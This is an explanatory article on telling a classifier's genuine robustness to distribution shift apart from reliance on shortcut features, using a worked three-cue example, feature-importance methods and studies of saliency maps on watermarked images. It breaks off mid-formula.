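# Distinguishing robustness to distribution shift from reliance on shortcut features

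## What a change in accuracy can and cannot show

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example chest X-rays into those that show pneumonia and those that do not. To build one, a developer collects examples, each labelled with its correct category, and a training algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs closely match the labels. The result is a trained model. A feature is any property of an input that the model could use, such as a column in a table, the shape of an object in a photograph, or an image that accompanies a question. The model's accuracy is the share of test data it classifies correctly, where test data are labelled examples that were not used in training.

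A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data on which people test or use it. Developers usually get their training and test data by splitting one pool of examples at random, so the two resemble each other, but the data a model is later used on often differ. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict from demographic data whether a person has a job. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland.

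Two accuracy figures are not enough to show that the model is brittle, or that it would have been robust if it had stayed at 70%. Employment in Maryland may be harder for any model to predict from the same demographic columns. And a model that stayed at 70% may have relied on a quirk of the data that the two states share and a third state lacks.

### Core features, shortcut features and robustness

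A quirk of that kind is a shortcut feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label can change or vanish elsewhere. A core feature is one whose relation to the label should hold wherever people will use the model. A common example of a shortcut is a model that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. Medical examples are more worrying. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a pneumonia detector that responded to a metal token, visible in the corner of the image, that technicians lay on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals place the token slightly differently, so its position helped to predict how common the disease was. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for collapsed lung that responded to chest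 tubes, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. Patients with an undiagnosed collapsed lung, for whom a detector matters most, have no tube.

When people call a model robust based on test results, they mean that its performance holds up, regardless of which features it uses. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A model that reads metal tokens meets this definition as long as the tokens appear in their usual places in every circumstance tested. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so a claim of robustness has to state which aspect of performance should stay stable and against which changes. It notes that in computer vision alone, the word has covered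 ordinary accuracy on held-out data, accuracy on corrupted images and resistance to deliberate attack. A model that is robust to one kind of corruption, such as blur, can still be useless at another hospital.

### Three questions about a feature

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three questions. The first is whether the feature is informative, meaning that it helps to predict the label in the data. One can answer this from the data before any model exists. The second is whether a particular model uses the feature. Reliance is the extent to which the trained model's predictions depend on it. The third is whether the feature's relation to the label will hold elsewhere. The developer cannot answer this from the training data, because it concerns places from which they have no data yet.

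Measuring how informative a feature is does not reveal how far a model relies on it, even in very simple settings. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets with two features. They controlled how reliably each feature indicated the label and, separately, how easily a network could extract it, for example by giving the feature a larger numerical range. When both features were 90% reliable, the networks relied more on the easier one. With a large enough advantage in ease, they did so even when it was the less reliable of the two. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was one feature. The network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, although the colour of the smaller one was a better guide to the label.

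The best possible classifier may rely partly on the weaker feature, so Hermann and colleagues measure a model's bias by comparing its reliance on that feature with the best classifier's, rather than with zero.

A feature can have a stable relation to the label without causing it, so asking whether it causes the label does not quite answer the third question. Bell and Wang give the example of the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because the moon's phase drives both. Neither causes the other, but one could predict the tidal range quite well from the brightness. They also complain, fairly, that researchers who want correlations to "generalise" rarely specify to which data. No relation holds in every conceivable dataset, so without that specification every feature counts as a shortcut.

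### Competing definitions of a shortcut

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of a shortcut. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), it does so when it relies on a feature that, in training but not in deployment, adds information about the label beyond what the core feature carries.

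The two definitions differ on a well-known dataset in which a model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, both in the world and in the dataset. Under the first definition, the background is still a shortcut, because the developer wanted the model to judge the bird. If the developer had asked for a classification by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious. Under the second definition, the background is a shortcut only if it stops adding information once the model is in use.

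Bell and Wang read 287 papers to see why researchers call a correlation "spurious", a term close in meaning to "shortcut". In 44% of the papers the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Many papers gave more than one reason. Only 4% used the causal definition that is standard in statistics.

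For questions about distribution shift, the natural way to define a shortcut feature is by how the data change, but the feature's relation to the label need not disappear at test time. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) requires only that the feature's distribution within each class differ between training and test. This also covers a feature whose relation to the label reverses, so that it points to the wrong label.

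### An example with three cues

A small artificial example allows exact calculations. The label is binary and each value occurs half the time, so guessing yields 50% accuracy. Three binary cues predict the label. Core cue c agrees with it 90% of the time, while core cue d and shortcut s each agree with it 80% of the time. The cues are independent given the label, meaning that among inputs with the same label, whether one cue is right has no bearing on whether another is.

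Three models work from these cues.

| Model | Rule | Accuracy on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| M | majority vote of c, d and s | 92.8% |
| A | follow c alone | 90% |
| S | follow s alone | 80% |

The figure for M is the probability that at least two cues are right. All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. Only c and d are right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144, and the probability is the same for only c and s. Only d and s are right with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. The sum is 0.928.

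No rule does better. The only doubtful case is when d and s agree but contradict c, the strongest single cue. In that case the pair is right with probability 0.064 and c with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, so it is better to follow the pair. In every other split, c agrees with one of the other cues, and following those two is clearly right. M's 92.8% is therefore the accuracy ceiling for these data, the best accuracy any model could reach from the information in the inputs.

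All three cues are informative, but model A ignores both s and the core cue d. Models M and S both rely on the shortcut, s. It is a shortcut because of a stipulation about other data, so nobody could identify it as one from the table. M has the best possible score, partly because it uses s. With c and d alone, the best policy would be to follow c, which would give 90% accuracy. A developer who looked only at the original data would be right not to prefer A.

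Real features are rarely binary and almost never independent in this way. The example is useful because its ceiling is known exactly, which is never the case for X-rays. We can also compute exact importance scores for each cue, and the exact accuracy after removing or reversing one.

### When accuracy holds

A model that scores the same on shifted data as on the original data may be robust. In that case, the shift disturbed shortcuts the model could have used, but its accuracy held because it relies on features whose relation to the label did not change. Alternatively, the model may rely on a shortcut that the shift did not disturb. For example, if s still agrees with the label 80% of the time in the new data, model S scores 80% on both datasets. Judged only by the drop in accuracy, model S is as robust as any model, even though it is the worst of the three.

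This happens with real benchmarks. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer a question by selecting a passage from a given text. All the models were trained on one dataset, SQuAD. The team ranked them by their scores on five other datasets commonly used to test whether such models generalize, and then by their reliance on known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. They measured reliance by how much accuracy dropped between SQuAD validation questions that a shortcut can solve and those that it cannot.

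For three of the five test datasets, the two rankings differed on which model was the most robust. Choosing the winner on some of them could mean choosing a model with a 23% larger average dependence on shortcuts. This is probably because the datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD. Most new models trained on these datasets relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a SQuAD-trained model did, and for two of the datasets the reliance was about five times as large. The study covers only shortcuts that earlier work had identified, so it may well miss others.

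Across many models, those that score higher on the original data also score higher on the shifted data, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. Many took this as a sign that shortcuts seldom do harm in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and show that the pattern disappears when a shift meets them. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the pattern, which they take to mean that those benchmarks lack the harmful change in the shortcut that they are supposed to test.

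Accuracy averaged over a whole test set can also hide failures in part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,800 chest X-ray models on images from a hospital source outside the training data. Over the whole shifted test set, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86. Within a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images, it was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the original data tended to be less accurate on that subset.

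A subset that an algorithm selected to make the correlation negative warrants a little suspicion, so the team selected images with one group of models and checked the result on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the images that models most often got wrong showed a weak one, which counts against the idea that the selected images are merely difficult. The result is good evidence that something in the original data misleads the better-scoring models on a large share of the new images, but it does not identify the feature responsible.

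### When accuracy falls

A fall in accuracy also has two possible explanations. In misplaced reliance, the model depends on a feature whose relation to the label has changed, although other features that could still predict the label remain in the input. In loss of signal, the change removes information about the label and so lowers the accuracy ceiling. A radiologist would also miss pneumonia if the X-ray were blurred enough, but that would not show that the radiologist had been relying on a shortcut.

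Learning theory has a counterpart to this second reading. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives an upper bound on a model's expected loss (a measure of its error) on shifted data. One term in the bound is an "environment gap", the difference between the lowest expected losses attainable on the original and on the shifted data. This gap does not depend on the learning algorithm, so better training cannot shrink it.

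Loss of signal is a particular risk with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to chosen features of the test inputs to see how the model responds. Researchers tend to perturb features they suspect the model of using, and these are often informative. In the three-cue example, blanking out c sharply lowers model A's accuracy. But c is a core cue and the strongest of the three, so blanking it out also lowers the ceiling, and A's drop is not evidence of a shortcut.

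The two readings can both be true of the same fall in accuracy, and splitting the fall into parts does not necessarily separate them. Cai and colleagues divide a fall in performance into the parts due to a larger share of examples that were already hard in the training data, a changed relation between features and label, and examples that were rare or absent in training. To compare similar examples from the two datasets, they train a second classifier to tell the datasets apart and give the most weight to examples it cannot confidently assign to either.

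This is useful for deciding what to do next. For instance, if rare examples caused the loss, a survey of those groups in Maryland would help. But each component measures one model's loss under different conditions, and none compares that model with the best possible one. Suppose the changed relation accounted for most of the nine points lost between West Virginia and Maryland. The model might have relied on a demographic pattern peculiar to West Virginia when the same columns contained a more reliable one. Or demographics might be less predictive of employment in Maryland, and even the best possible model would have lost accuracy. Deciding between these explanations requires an estimate of the highest achievable accuracy in each state.

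## How the importance of a feature is estimated

To tell whether a model relies on the wrong feature, one must first measure which features it relies on. Most measures of feature importance are based on how much worse the model's predictions become when the information in a feature is removed. They differ in how they remove it, so their scores can differ a great deal.

A feature importance score can describe one trained model, the training procedure that produced it, or the data. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package of the same name, treats these as separate targets. Scores for the data are the hardest to estimate because they depend on the best possible predictor, which even a strong model can only approximate.

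### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, needs only a finished model and some test data. One measures the model's loss, shuffles the values of one feature among the test examples so that each example receives some other example's value, and measures the loss again without retraining. The score is the increase:

importance of x = E[L(y, f(x′, r))] − E[L(y, f(x, r))]

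Here f is the model, y the label, x the feature, x′ its shuffled version, r the other features, L the loss and E an average over the test data. Shuffling keeps the same values in the same proportions but removes their relation to the label. Because a single shuffle may give an unusually high or low estimate, analysts usually repeat the procedure and average the results.

In the three-cue example, the loss is the error rate, so the scores are percentage points of accuracy. A shuffled cue matches the label half the time. If c is shuffled, the majority-vote model M is right whenever d and s are both right (probability 0.64) and half the time when exactly one of them is right (probability 0.32). Its accuracy is then 0.64 + 0.16 = 80%, down 12.8 points from 92.8%. If s is shuffled instead, the corresponding probabilities for c and d are 0.72 and 0.26, so M's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.13 = 85%, down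 7.8 points.

The score measures how much this model, as it stands, depends on the feature. A feature can be informative and still score zero, as cue d does for model A, which ignores it. It is also risky to infer from a non-zero score that a feature is informative. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, prove that a non-zero score guarantees an association between feature and label if the feature is independent of the other features among examples with the same label. The three cues meet that condition because we stipulated it, but features in real tables seldom do.

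### Leaving a feature out and refitting

The other obvious way to remove a feature is to delete its column and train again. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

importance of x = E[L(y, g(r))] − E[L(y, f(x, r))]

where g is a new model that the same training procedure produces from the remaining features. The question is now how much accuracy would suffer if nobody had ever recorded the feature. Image researchers apply a similar idea when they remove parts of pictures and retrain.

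Without c, the best rule is to follow d or s, which gives 80% accuracy. If either s or d is removed instead, the best rule is model A's, which gives 90%. The table compares these losses with the results of shuffling, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Method | c | d | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, model M | 12.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Shuffle, model A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffle, model S | 0 | 0 | 30 |
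| Refit the best model | 12.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The two methods give the same estimate for c but differ by 5 points for s, because M still gives s a full vote after s is shuffled. Cues c and d disagree on 26% of inputs. On those inputs the shuffled s determines M's answer at random, so M is right on half of them, or 13% of all inputs. A refitted model would follow c there and be right on 18% of all inputs. The estimates for c match because, when c is removed and d and s disagree, no rule can do better than chance.

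The relevant number depends on the decision. If the shortcut s stops working at a new hospital, M loses 7.8 points, because a deployed model is not refitted automatically. For a developer deciding whether to train a model without s, the relevant loss is 2.8 points.

Refitting can understate the importance of features that overlap. If two columns are near-copies of each other, deleting either one barely reduces the model's performance, even when together they hold most of the signal. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) used data on hourly bicycle rentals and found that temperature looked important when they shuffled it without retraining the model, but quite unimportant when they retrained the model with temperature scrambled, presumably because season and month fill in for it. They recommend removing correlated features in pairs as well as individually.

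### Why shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

Shuffling breaks the feature's link to the label, as intended, but it also breaks its links to every other feature. If a table lists one person born in 1950 who left school in 1968 and another born in 1990 who left in 2008, swapping the school-leaving years means the second person left school 22 years before being born. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical table with columns for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The contradiction can also be purely arithmetical. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes data in which one feature, the density of a flash of light, is calculated from the flash's brightness, width and length. After shuffling the width, the recorded density no longer matches the density calculated from those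 three values.

No training example resembles the shuffled rows, so the model's output on them depends on how its algorithm extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch show the effect with two features correlated at 0.9, of which only the first influences the outcome. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 points. Near the data, the second feature correctly had no effect on the forests' predictions. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree used training points from one end of the data or the other, and a split on the second feature often determined which end. Shuffling moves many test points into those corners, so an irrelevant feature receives a substantial importance score.

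Their larger simulation has ten features with known coefficients. Features 1 to 5 have the same coefficient, and features 1 and 2 are correlated with each other. At a correlation of 0.9, both random forests and neural networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, and often above a feature whose true coefficient was 20% larger. Plain linear regression kept the right order, but this is only limited reassurance because the true relationship was also linear, which let the model extrapolate accurately.

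In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two features were almost identical and unrelated to the outcome, but the fitted linear model contained 0.36 times one minus 0.36 times the other. These terms almost cancel in real data, but shuffling either feature stops them from cancelling, so the importance score makes both features look important. One could defend the score because the model would make errors if the two features differed, but then the score describes behaviour under a shift that may never happen.

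### Keeping the replacement values plausible

Conditional permutation uses the same formula as ordinary shuffling but draws the replacement x′ from the values that x tends to take given the other features. For example, a man's pregnancy status can only be replaced with "not pregnant". The score measures how much worse the model performs without the information that only x supplies.

For model M, conditional permutation gives 12.8 points for c and 6.6 each for d and s. Model S uses only s. Ordinary shuffling of s lowers its accuracy by 30 points, but conditional permutation lowers it by only 9.0. The cues c and d predict the label well, and s usually agrees with them, so a value of s inferred from c and d still gives the correct label 71% of the time. A low conditional score can therefore mean that other features carry much of the same information, even if the model doesn't use them.

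Conditional permutation requires a model of how each feature depends on the others. This is why the full title of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), which presents the extrapolation argument, adds that importance "requires at least one more model".

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) offers several versions of that extra model. The most successful converts each feature to a bell-curve scale by rank, predicts each feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the result to the original scale. This keeps every value within the range seen in the data. If the features' dependence is a Gaussian copula (roughly, if they are jointly normal after the conversion), the new rows follow exactly the same distribution as the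 real ones. The second version makes the same conversion but generates "knockoffs", artificial features that imitate the dependence among the originals. The third avoids large replacements by moving a feature in small steps around its actual value.

In the ten-feature simulation, the first two remedies came close to the true scores for linear models and neural networks, with more scatter for random forests. The two indices built on small steps did worse. One was far from the true scores, and the other scored the correlated pair as if the features were independent. However, the true scores in this test are themselves conditional. They fall from 0.167 to 0.033 for each feature in the pair as the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.9, so someone who thinks features with equal coefficients should receive equal importance scores would not count the second index's result as a failure.

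The Boston house-price dataset provides the clearest case for the remedies. In a linear regression with interaction terms, ordinary shuffling made the share of land zoned for large plots the most important feature, with a score of about 220. Predicting the average price for every house would give a mean squared error of only 84, so the model's predictions on the shuffled rows were far worse than simply guessing the average. The rank-based remedy reduced the score to 0.72, but knockoffs reduced it only to 54, even though the two methods have similar theoretical guarantees. Extrapolation mattered much less for the random forest on these data, unlike in Hooker and Mentch's simulations, so the type of model alone is not enough to predict how badly shuffling will mislead.

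### Dividing the credit among features

Shuffling and refitting both remove a feature while all the others are present. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, also consider what a feature contributes when others are missing. Let v(S) be the performance that a set of features S makes possible, compared with having no features. With p features in all, the score of feature j is

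φ(j) = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that excludes j. The weights amount to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what j adds when its turn comes.

For the three cues, v(S) is the best accuracy achievable from the cues in S, minus the 50% from guessing. Cue s adds 30 points if it comes first, nothing if it comes second and 2.8 if it comes last. Each position is equally common, so the Shapley value of s is the average, 10.9. The value of d is the same, and that of c is 20.9. The main attraction of Shapley values is that they add up to the whole advantage of M over guessing, here 42.8 points. The drawback is that 10.9 is not the drop in accuracy from any actual event, such as losing s.

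These scores describe the data. Scoring a fixed model requires deciding what it predicts when a feature is "absent", usually by averaging its output over possible values of that feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that one can average over all values in the data or only over those that are consistent with the remaining features, and that the two averages are equal only if the features are independent.

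The score s receives in model A, which follows c alone, depends on how we average the model's output. If we average over all values of c, the result does not depend on s, so s scores zero. If we instead average over the values of c that are likely given s, the result leans towards the category s indicates, because the two cues match 74% of the time. That category is correct 80% of the time, so rounding the averaged output to the more likely category gives s a score of 10 points, even though A never reads s. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, found the same effect in a simulation with two features correlated at 0.6, where the irrelevant feature received a clearly non-zero Shapley score.

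Averaging over all values avoids this problem but brings back impossible combinations. Borgonovo and colleagues examined one Boston house with an actual price of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and a predicted price of 6.0. SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley scores on single predictions, gave the property-tax rate a score of 448. To calculate that score, it ran the regression on combinations of feature values for which the predicted price went as low as minus one million dollars.

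### Suppressors: useful features that do not predict the label

Most of these methods give a high score to some features that carry no information about the label on their own. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to determine whether a reading is high for that patient. Age is a suppressor, meaning a feature that helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature that does carry the signal.

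*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the mechanism with a two-feature example. The label y is +1 or −1, feature x1 is y plus some noise, and feature x2 is that same noise. Since x2 is independent of y, a model that uses only x2 can do no better than guess. But x1 − x2 equals y, so a model that uses both features can predict y exactly. If the noise has a variance of 1, shuffling x1 raises that model's mean squared error from 0 to 4, and shuffling x2 raises it from 0 to 2. The suppressor, x2, therefore gets half the importance score of x1, even though only x1 contains information about y.

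For a slightly more general version of the problem, Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for most of the popular methods they analysed, including gradients, permutation importance and SHAP. One exception is a method that scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which correctly gives x2 a score of zero.

Researchers disagree about whether the other methods are wrong. Haufe and colleagues hold that a score suitable for diagnosing models should be non-zero only for features statistically associated with the label. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that it should be zero only for features that add no information about the label once the other features are known. No score can meet both requirements, because x2 has no association with y but adds a great deal of information about y once x1 is known.

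For distribution shift, the second requirement seems the better guide to what could break the model. If the noise in x1 and x2 were no longer correlated at a new site, the model would fail there. The first requirement better avoids false alarms, since a suppressor such as x2, which never predicts the label by itself, is not a shortcut. Testing the association between feature and label directly helps in practice. A feature with a high importance score but no association of its own with the label may be a suppressor, although it may also matter through an interaction. For example, two coin flips together determine whether they match, but neither result alone helps predict a match.

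### Gradient-based attribution for a single input

Shuffling a single pixel across thousands of photographs would reveal little, so people who work with images usually ask which parts of one particular picture mattered. The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each pixel changes slightly. The gradient can miss a feature the model depends on. The cues in the three-cue example are binary, but flipping one is a fair analogue of changing a pixel slightly. All three cues agree on 58% of inputs, and on those, flipping any one leaves M's answer unchanged, so a purely local method would assign no importance to any of them.

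Integrated Gradients deals with this by following a straight line from a reference input x′, often an all-black image, to the actual input x, and adding up the gradients on the way:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, using rules to divide it among the inputs. The choice of method affects the explanation, and Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

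The result is a heat map, and such maps helped make shortcut features widely known. In a much-cited 2019 case, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mainly on pictures of horses. Nobody had checked whether LRP would also highlight the watermark for a model that had learned nothing from it, but many readers concluded that the map showed what the model had learned.

### The cat and dog watermark study

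Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran that check in *Feature salience*. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark predicted the label. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it did not predict the label. The last version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on each version, using five random splits of the data and five starting points, and tested every model on all three versions.

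The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, times 100. The area is the probability that the model rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so random guessing scores 50.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

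The confounded model scores highest on data like its training data, but its score falls by 13 points when the watermark stops predicting the label. The images in that test set are not much harder, since the balanced model scores 88.6 on them. The scores in the table therefore show, without heat maps, that the confounded model had learned a shortcut.

A useful heat map should distinguish the confounded model from the balanced one. Clark and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two variants of LRP. They showed each model every test image with and without the watermark, and divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermark area by the average per pixel in the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark, and with it the ratio was around 2 whichever data the model was trained on.

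Whether the test picture contained a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. When confounded models were compared with balanced ones, whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for 2% or 3%. The ratios for the watermark area were highest in the models trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, produced similar-looking maps.

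One objection is that the watermark did affect those models. The no-watermark model's score drops from 89.8 to 87.1 on balanced data, so a map that highlights the unfamiliar pattern may reflect a real sensitivity to it. The balanced model might also use the watermark's pixels as a suppressor, to reconstruct the fur beneath. The researchers discarded the sign of the attributions, which might have shown that the watermark pushed the confounded model towards "dog".

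These objections cannot explain what happened when the team reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained models performed as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP gave the watermark less attribution than the same area received without it, and Integrated Gradients did so for the confounded and balanced models. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still gave it more. For Integrated Gradients, this may be because the formula multiplies by the pixel's distance from the reference. If the reference is all zeros, that distance is the pixel's own value, which is small for a white watermark under the reversed encoding. The LRP variant that changed direction reduces to gradient times input in a simple class of networks, so multiplying by the pixel's value probably explains its change too.

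A second experiment, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, used overall brightness instead of the watermark. The performance of the model trained on confounded brightness fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced data. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to brightness in brighter pictures, regardless of how the model was trained. The fifth, deconvolution, behaved as one would want, because its scores responded to darkening and brightening only in the confounded model.

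### How far the watermark result extends

The study tested one family of networks and five attribution methods at their default settings. It did not test permutation, refitting or accuracy-based Shapley scores. These measure a change in performance, so brightness alone does not raise a pixel's score. They still have the problems with suppressors and, where they create unrealistic inputs, with extrapolation.

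Heat maps can contain information about a model's training. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combined LRP maps over many pictures of horses and zebras, for models trained with different shares of watermarked images. The larger that share, the higher the watermark ranked among image regions. Every model was tested on the same pictures, all of them watermarked, so the watermark was equally conspicuous in each test. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar trend for a method that traces a prediction back to regions of particular training images.

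The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses clean pictures as a different kind of control. Its demonstration adds a small white square to the corner of every training picture of a car and none of a cat. On clean test pictures, which lack the square, the strongest point on a Grad-CAM map, which highlights regions using gradients in a late layer of the network, still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. The square's brightness cannot explain these results because the square was absent. Clark and colleagues saw no such effect on their clean pictures, but they did not test Grad-CAM, and their watermark was a weaker clue, present on 80% of one class and 20% of the other.

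Even when a map responds to training, it can poorly measure how much the model relies on a feature. In the zebra experiment, as the share of training images with watermarks rose beyond a quarter, the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy gap between watermarked and clean pictures grew from 3.6 points to 50. By then, the model labeled every picture with a watermark a zebra and every picture without one a horse.

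## Theory and simulated data: separating lost signal from misplaced reliance

An importance score measures how much a model's performance drops when a feature changes. To judge whether the drop shows a fault in the model, we also need to know how much the performance of the best possible model would have dropped.

Define a model's shortfall as the accuracy ceiling minus the model's accuracy. Accuracy is then the ceiling minus the shortfall, on the original data and on the changed data alike, and subtracting one from the other gives

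fall in accuracy = fall in the ceiling + rise in the shortfall

The fall in the ceiling measures the loss of signal, which no model could have avoided. The rise in the shortfall measures what this model lost beyond that. Either quantity can be negative.

This identity holds for every model and every change to the data, so it is not evidence for anything, and it is only as accurate as the figures for the ceiling. With real data, researchers have to estimate the ceiling, usually by training a reference model on the changed data. If the reference model is weak, it underestimates the ceiling, and some of the shortfall is mistaken for lost signal.

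Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, make the same comparison in simulations of medical diagnosis, where they know the true probabilities. They compare a predictor derived from the training population with an "oracle" derived from the test population. The oracle's accuracy changes only because the new patients are harder or easier to diagnose. The gap in accuracy between the two predictors on the test population is the loss due to the shift. In one simulation, one group of patients was much easier to diagnose than the other, so a model could score higher just because a population contained more of that group. The two predictors must also use the same inputs, since adding the patient's age to a heart trace changes the best achievable accuracy.

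### Removing and reversing a cue

The three-cue example needs no estimates. Model M takes a majority vote of core cues c and d and shortcut s, model A follows only c, and model S follows only s. We can perturb a cue by removing it, which replaces its value with a coin flip, or by reversing it, which swaps its two values on every input. Reversing a cue that is right 80% of the time makes it right 20% of the time.

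| Change | Ceiling | M | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 92.8% | 90% | 80% |
| Remove c | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Remove s | 90% | 85% | 90% | 50% |
| Reverse s | 92.8% | 77.2% | 90% | 20% |

When c is removed, M loses 12.8 points. The ceiling falls by the same amount, so M's entire loss comes from lost signal. Model A loses 40 points, of which 27.2 are new shortfall, because it does not use the two remaining cues, which could still have given it 80%. Model S stays at 80% and looks like the most robust of the three, but its shortfall disappears only because the ceiling has fallen to 80%.

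Removing s lowers M's score by 7.8 points, of which 2.8 are loss of signal and 5.0 are new shortfall. Those 5.0 points are the gap found earlier between shuffling and refitting. Model S loses 30 points, of which 2.8 are loss of signal and 27.2 are new shortfall. Model A had the same new shortfall without c, although A relies on a core cue and S on a shortcut. The identity can show that a model put too much weight on one cue and neglected the others, but not whether relying on that cue was justified.

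A clean reversal of s loses no signal, because swapping the values a second time would restore the original data. A model adjusted for the swap could still reach 92.8%, so the ceiling is unchanged, and M's fall of 15.6 points and S's fall of 60 are entirely shortfall. Removing s mixes lost signal with shortfall, because it destroys information while the model still relies on s. Separating the two then requires estimating the new ceiling.

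M's 15.6 points measure how exposed M is to a reversal of the shortcut. They are not a training error, because M was the best possible model for the original data, and nothing in those data indicated that the shortcut would reverse. Reversing a core cue also causes large falls (reversing c takes A from 90% to 10%), so a reversal test proves that a model relies on a cue, but calling that reliance misplaced requires a reason from outside the test. A yes-or-no column is also much easier to reverse than, say, the outline of a lung, which has no obvious opposite.

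### What training produces in simulated data

We chose M, A and S by hand, but simulations can show which kind of model training tends to produce. Hermann and colleagues, who found that networks favour easily extracted features, start each artificial example from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature's "predictivity" is the share of examples in which its number's sign matches the label. They fix predictivity at 90% for the core feature and vary it for the shortcut. They then spread both numbers over a 100-dimensional input and scale up the shortcut's part to raise its "availability", the ease with which a network can extract it.

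After training networks on 3,200 examples, they tested them on a grid of 900 points that covers all combinations of the two numbers, including those where the features point to different classes. They calculated

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷᵢ sign(sᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ sign(cᵢ)| )

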